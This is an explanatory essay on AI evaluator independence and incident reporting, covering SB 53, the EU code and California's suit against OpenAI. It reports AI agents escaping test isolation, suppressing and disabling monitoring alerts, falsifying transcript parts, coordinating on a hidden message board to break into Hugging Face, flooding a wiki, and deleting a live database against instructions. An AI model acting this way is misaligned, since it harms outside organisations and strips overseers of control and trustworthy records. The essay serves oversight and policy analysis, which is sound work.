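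Kalkar and colleagues propose a levy that companies could not opt out of. The money would go to an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators control. Evaluators would bid for each job with a detailed plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bidders with the right skills and security. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of qualifications but couldn't choose a replacement. The evaluator's payment would not depend on the result.

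Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto, much like the repeat readings in Gujarat. A separate authority would settle disputes over access. If a company still withheld evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, so the company couldn't pass by refusing. The proposal goes further than the others in limiting developers' power over evaluators, but it requires legislation and several institutions that don't exist yet. Some of the paper's authors also work for evaluation organisations that might benefit from such a fund.

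State evaluators depend less on companies for money and more on politicians. Kalkar and colleagues warn of changing political priorities, limited budgets and salary caps, which matter when governments compete with AI companies for staff. Public funding doesn't guarantee access to companies' systems unless the law also requires companies to grant it, as the AI Act does for the European Commission.

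A levy with compulsory access would give developers the least power to punish an evaluator. Until legislators create one, philanthropic funding with public disclosure of redactions is probably better than direct payment, at least for organisations that can raise enough money.

### An experiment with assigned evaluators

Researchers could adapt the Gujarat experiment to test whether letting developers choose their evaluators biases the results. They would start with narrow questions, such as whether a company's records support a particular safety claim. For each question, an outside body would randomly decide whether the developer picked an evaluator from an approved pool or received one at random from the same pool. Fees and access would be the same in both cases, so the comparison would isolate the effect of the developer's choice, which the Gujarat experiment couldn't do.

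A second team with no prospect of work from the developer would repeat every assessment without knowing who chose the first evaluator. The main result would be how often each group of first evaluators approved a claim that the second team rejected.

About 40 assessments in each group would give a study an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Gujarat, 29% compared with 5%, at the usual 5% significance level. If the true rates were 10% and 5%, the study would need about 435 in each group, and more if results from the same company tended to be similar. With so few leading developers, a study could realistically detect a large bias but might miss a small one.

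The second team could also be wrong, so the organisers could include some cases with a known fault, such as a missing test record or a model trained to conceal errors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work, where feasible, without telling them which cases are simulated. The organisers could then compare how often evaluators chosen by the developer found the known faults with how often other evaluators did.

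## Do incident reports reveal what testing misses?

Even an independent evaluator finds only the problems its tests can reveal. An incident report describes something that has already gone wrong, so it can cover failures nobody predicted. Reports can also cover events inside a company that no outside tester could have seen.

Incident reports draw on far more use than any test does. The chatbot with the rare fault gives about 100 people a day dangerous advice about doses. If one in 20 of them connects the advice with what happened next, and one in 50 of those files a report, the company will receive about 36 reports a year (100 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 365). A reporting system that misses 99.9% of cases can therefore find a fault that 10,000 test conversations would probably miss, as long as somebody reads the reports and notices that they are alike.

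But nobody will report an incident if nobody connects the harm to the AI system. A man whose companion chatbot has slowly confirmed his delusions is unlikely to complain, because he believes what it tells him. A security hole written by a coding model may sit unused for years, and a thief who finds it has no reason to tell anyone. Agents may even interfere with the systems that would detect an incident, and a duty to report doesn't help when an incident leaves no alert. California's attorney general says that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

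### Seven choices in designing a system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) sets out seven choices that anyone building a reporting system has to make. The last column applies them to SB 53, California's law on frontier developers.

| Choice | Options | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies accountable | Some of both: officials collect reports, and the attorney general can seek penalties |
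| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and other outsiders can all play a part | Developers, and any members of the public who wish to, report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mainly catastrophic safety incidents |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Mostly harm events; one clause can cover near misses |
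| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for the public |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What follows a report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Review by the office, then yearly anonymised totals |

To illustrate the fourth choice, suppose a model has never learned that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure. This gap is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when the company releases the model to people who take blood pressure tablets. If the chatbot tells a man that ibuprofen is safe for him and his pharmacist corrects the advice before he takes any, that is a near miss. If he takes the pills and ends up in hospital, it is a harm event. A reporting system limited to harm events would not record the problem until someone was hurt.

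Wei and Heim found that few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. Engineers will describe their mistakes more freely to a body that can't fine their company, but victims who want redress need a body with that power. They suggest that a government wanting both may need separate systems. Regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run voluntary ones. These agencies may also be more willing to invite reports, since a regulator can worry that a large number of them will make it look ineffective.

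### How nine industries report failures

Wei and Heim compared nine American industries with well-established reporting. Each combines several systems, and the table gives one example from each.

| Industry | Example of reporting |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant operators must report emergencies to the regulator within an hour of declaring them |
| Aviation | Crew and ground staff can report near misses to NASA in confidence |
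| Pesticides | Farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories, state governments and federal agencies all pass on information |
| Pharmaceuticals | Manufacturers must report serious, unexpected drug reactions within 15 days; doctors and patients may report too |
| Cybersecurity | Companies exchange warnings through information-sharing centres for their industry |
| Dams | A national directory combines material from federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections |
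| Rail | Railways must report accidents to their regulator, and staff at participating railways can report close calls to NASA |
| Workplace safety | Employers must report a death within eight hours |
| Healthcare | Hospitals can send reports to patient safety organisations, and federal law limits their use in lawsuits |

Pesticides are probably the closest comparison for chatbots. A farm worker may fall ill in one state from a product made in another, and the doctor who treats him may know nothing about the manufacturer. Someone harmed by a chatbot's advice might likewise tell a doctor, a relative or a lawyer, and the developer may never hear about it. Wei and Heim therefore want several reporting systems aimed at different people, and they note that some developers give users no way to report harm.

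Nuclear power is a better comparison for an agent that escapes from a test, because in both cases the operator has most of the evidence and outsiders depend on its honesty. A public hotline would be of little use, because the developer's own staff have to notice the escape and need somewhere safe to report it.

### A pilot's report to NASA

Wei and Heim call the Aviation Safety Reporting System the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, gave the job of running it to NASA, which has no power over airlines or pilots.

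Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 300 feet above her assigned altitude. No other aircraft is near, and she descends. She may have broken an FAA rule, and the FAA can suspend her licence, so without protection she would have good reason to keep quiet. Under the scheme:

1. She sends NASA an account within ten days. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can also report.
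2. Analysts read it and may phone her with questions. They then return the slip with her name on it, which serves as her proof that she reported, and remove details that could identify her.
3. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming her.
4. NASA publishes anonymised accounts in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

The FAA may still learn about the mistake another way, perhaps from radar records. It can then find that she broke the rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the mistake was inadvertent and she has no recent violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A pilot therefore risks very little by reporting a near miss, and other pilots can read what confused her.

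American aviation can keep near-miss reports confidential without hiding crashes because accidents go to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them and publishes its findings. Like the body that collects near-miss reports, the board doesn't regulate anyone.

### The 2026 record

AI has no equivalent of either body, so the public learned about the incidents of 2026 from companies, victims and outside researchers. A dash means the accounts of an incident don't establish that detail.

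| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Notice and disclosure | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file so that it could cite it | October 2025 | — | 16 September 2026, about 11 months later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents filled a dormant German wiki with posts | Spring 2026 | Weeks before publication, according to Reuters | Researchers published on 4 September; OpenAI acknowledged it on 5 September | Outside researchers |
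| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | — | 30 July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agents put shared working files on the public internet | April 2026 | — | 16 September, about five months later | OpenAI |
| OpenAI models reached Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | — | 10 September, 84 days later | — |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | Linked to its own agents on 20 July | Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

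The two file-sharing cases come from The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, which adds that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months late. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's three breaches in July.

The Hugging Face breach has the shortest delay in the table, and OpenAI deserves some credit for going public a day after it connected the breach to its own agents. But Hugging Face had already announced a break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that warning signs had appeared much earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the security team made repairs and allowed testing to resume. The leaders handling that response didn't know about the message board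 or understand how much the agents were communicating. Six days after the attack on Hugging Face began, nobody at OpenAI had connected it to the company's agents.

Before the breach became a public incident, it was a near miss that one team knew about but another did not. A good internal reporting system might have prevented the breach, but an outside tester with an API account could not have.

In the wiki case, outsiders needed no access to OpenAI. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI already knew about the episode but had chosen not to make it public. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior,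 warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. CNA also mentions an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages, which OpenAI acknowledged only after others had reported it.

The delays in the table range from ten days to about 11 months, but they probably understate how long companies take to disclose incidents, because the table includes only incidents that someone has disclosed. Any 2026 incident that a company is still keeping quiet already has a longer delay than one from the same week that has been disclosed.

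### Would the law have required a report?

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its safety practices matched SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, so it could not claim that it had no rules to follow. Two of the year's incidents show how much those rules cover.

The Hugging Face breach arguably meets SB 53's definition under the part that covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The other parts require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, and the breach doesn't fit them. The agents got around their isolation and falsified small parts of some transcripts, though a lawyer could dispute whether they deceived OpenAI or merely evaded its controls. The law exempts deception during a test designed to elicit it, but this test was designed to elicit hacking. OpenAI called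 the breach a "warning shot", which makes it harder to argue that the risk was immaterial.

If it does, the deadline depends on when OpenAI "discovered" the incident. Counting from 20 July, when staff linked their agents to Hugging Face, the 15 days ended on 4 August. If the discovery was the internal team's observation in late May, the report was due by mid-June, almost four weeks before the attack began. The law would have been most useful under this second reading, but the reading is weaker because the team had seen only unauthorised communication and internet access, and may not have recognised either as deception or as a sign of catastrophic risk.

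The EU's code is easier to apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* says the code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a serious breach, and OpenAI knew on 20 July that its models were involved, so a report would have been due on 25 July. OpenAI's public statement on 21 July wouldn't have met this requirement, because the report must go to the authorities. OpenAI might reply that the AI Act regulates models on the European market, and that the main model in the attack was never on any market.

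The German wiki incident almost certainly falls outside both texts, so the reporting deadlines would probably never have started in either place. Nobody was hurt, and thousands of unwanted posts on an abandoned site don't demonstrate a higher risk of catastrophe unless the agents were using them to deceive OpenAI about something much worse. The Next Web concludes that the case doesn't fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

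That gap matters because agents on both the wiki and the message board wrote to a shared place that their developer had not intended them to use. The result was clutter on the wiki, but agents on the message board organised a break-in. A law that requires reports only after serious harm will cover events like the break-in and miss those like the clutter, which might have served as a warning.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

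On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. No court has ruled on any of the lawsuit's allegations.

The case rests on two legal grounds, both much older than SB 53. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk, and that this risk outweighs the testing's social value.

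International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking court orders, the return of money or property gained unfairly, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation. For 80 violations, the penalty would be only $200,000 per defendant, but it could be far larger if the court counted a separate violation for each person OpenAI had misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than either sum.

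According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that agents had escaped its control in tests more than 80 times. The complaint doesn't claim that these were all attacks on the scale of the Hugging Face breach, though Bonta's press statement can give that impression by shortening the figure to "80 known incidents". Some may have been as harmless as an agent uploading a file, and readers can't tell how many were serious without a description of each one.

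The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped before the July attack. OpenAI's own timeline supports the claim that it missed signs, but not that anyone deliberately ignored them. Bonta's office says the full scope remains unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

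OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the breach, including publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. He said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other companies' incidents support his first point, but they are irrelevant to whether OpenAI misled anyone about its own testing.

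The alleged figure is far higher than the number of incidents OpenAI had described publicly. If it is accurate, an attorney general's investigation uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not voluntarily disclosed.

### Why a count is not a failure rate

Neither 80 incidents nor any other count shows how often a company's agents fail. The number of published incidents depends on at least four things:

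published incidents = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share published

Suppose two companies each run a million agent tasks. The first company's agents fail once in 10,000 tasks, or 100 times. The company notices 80 of these failures and publishes reports on 40. The second company's agents fail once in 1,000 tasks, or 1,000 times, but the company notices only 100 of these failures and publishes reports on 10. The second company publishes a quarter as many reports even though its agents fail ten times as often.

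The best-known public databases are the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Vulnerability Database, which all accept submissions from anyone. Wei and Heim call them good first steps but say that they also often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society, whereas government and industry support the directory of dam failures.

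Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a more specialised catalogue. They collected 602 candidate reports about AI agents from 17 types of source and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record has a source, a supporting quotation and a label showing whether a real party suffered harm or somebody only demonstrated that harm was possible. One record of real harm is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. Somebody also demonstrated that an email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data, but this doesn't count as real harm because nobody documented an affected customer.

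In 336 of the records, a generative AI agent took the action itself, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That share mostly reflects where the records came from, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone. Across the whole catalogue, 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents in the field involved real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 from researchers' demonstrations and vulnerability reports. If researchers published another 100 harmless demonstrations by agents, the agent share would fall to about 19% (81 ÷ 436) without any agent becoming safer. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten largest sources, it rose to 40%.

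The comparison between types of agent is misleading for the same reason. Real harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents and 8% of those about assistants. But the records on autonomous agents include many more events from the field, so the gap may not mean that autonomy is dangerous. Nobody knows how many times either type ran without trouble. NASA similarly warns that its aviation reports can't be used to estimate how often something happens or whether it is becoming more common.

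The registry is more useful for checking what evaluators forgot to test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Every case has an attacker, and together they cover only 3 of the 12 parts of an agent system that the registry tracks. But the registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as the deleted database on Replit. An agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still destroy a customer's data without being attacked. This is the clearest evidence that incident reports reveal what tests miss, and it doesn't depend on the failure rate, because one well-documented case can be enough to justify a new test.

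### Confidential or public?

Evaluators can learn from an incident only if someone describes it to them, which is a strong argument for publishing reports. The people affected have an even stronger claim to be told, because they may need to change passwords, check records or warn their own customers. Public reports also let outsiders challenge a company's account, as the researchers who found the wiki posts did.

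The argument for confidentiality is that people will report more. It is strongest for near misses, which outsiders often can't discover themselves. Suppose an OpenAI employee who saw the message board in May could have sent a report to a body that, like NASA, had no power to punish her or the company. That body might have asked whether other teams had seen the same thing and warned other developers to check their own test systems. A public report at that stage could have shown attackers a weakness that OpenAI hadn't yet fixed. Wei and Heim similarly distinguish between sharing details of security holes, which they say carries risks, and sharing information about safety hazards, which they consider essential for learning.

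The aviation scheme wouldn't transfer easily, though. A pilot mainly fears the regulator, which can promise not to suspend her licence. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear her employer, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over how they handled information. She would need legal protection from dismissal, which SB 53 provides only for certain disclosures. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because thousands of pilots make similar mistakes but only a few companies run agents at this scale. Most people in the field would recognise OpenAI from an account of 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

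OpenAI controls its own public reporting system. Under the framework it published on 16 September, any employee can flag misbehaviour by a model, and safety staff investigate and decide whether to disclose it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the time limits as six business days for cases ready to publish, 12 for those needing minor investigation, and no fixed limit for complex ones. OpenAI says the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Allowing more time for complex cases is reasonable, but it leaves the incidents outsiders most need to hear about without a deadline. The company could fix this by publishing a short notice early and the full analysis later.

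Under the framework, a case like the German wiki could now appear in a report even though it probably meets neither legal definition. OpenAI released six reports with the framework and warned that they were not a complete list and did not show how often such behaviour occurs. That warning is correct, and outsiders cannot find out what the company left out.

Separate reporting systems would serve public scrutiny and learning better than a single compromise. When an incident harms outsiders, the people affected should be told promptly, and a public account should follow once it is safe to give one. Near misses could be reported confidentially to a body without enforcement powers, which would publish anonymised descriptions. SB 53 keeps developers' reports confidential and only requires the state to publish totals, so it limits public scrutiny without providing the detailed lessons that NASA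 publishes for pilots.

### California's first annual report

The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature its first annual report with those totals by 1 January 2027. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the annual report covers incidents that the office has reviewed, so an incident that a developer reports in late December might have to wait a year to be included.

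A total of zero could mean that no incident met the definition, that developers had failed to report some that did, or that the office hadn't finished its reviews. It would still show that the year's most widely discussed AI incident had not produced a reviewed report, and legislators could ask why.

If companies reported only two or three incidents under SB 53, that total could be roughly compared with the 80 losses of control alleged in the lawsuit. If the allegation is right, most of those events either fell outside the law's definition or went unreported, though some may have happened before it took effect in January 2026. Because the total would be anonymised, it wouldn't show which explanation was correct. A large total wouldn't show that AI had become more dangerous, because it might reflect careful reporting by one company.

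The office could make the report much more useful, without naming anyone, by saying how many incidents fell under each part of the definition, how many involved models used only inside a company, and how long developers took to report incidents after discovering them. It could also say how many reports came from the public and whether any described an event the developer had not reported. Even one such case would show legislators that they can't rely on developers' reports alone.
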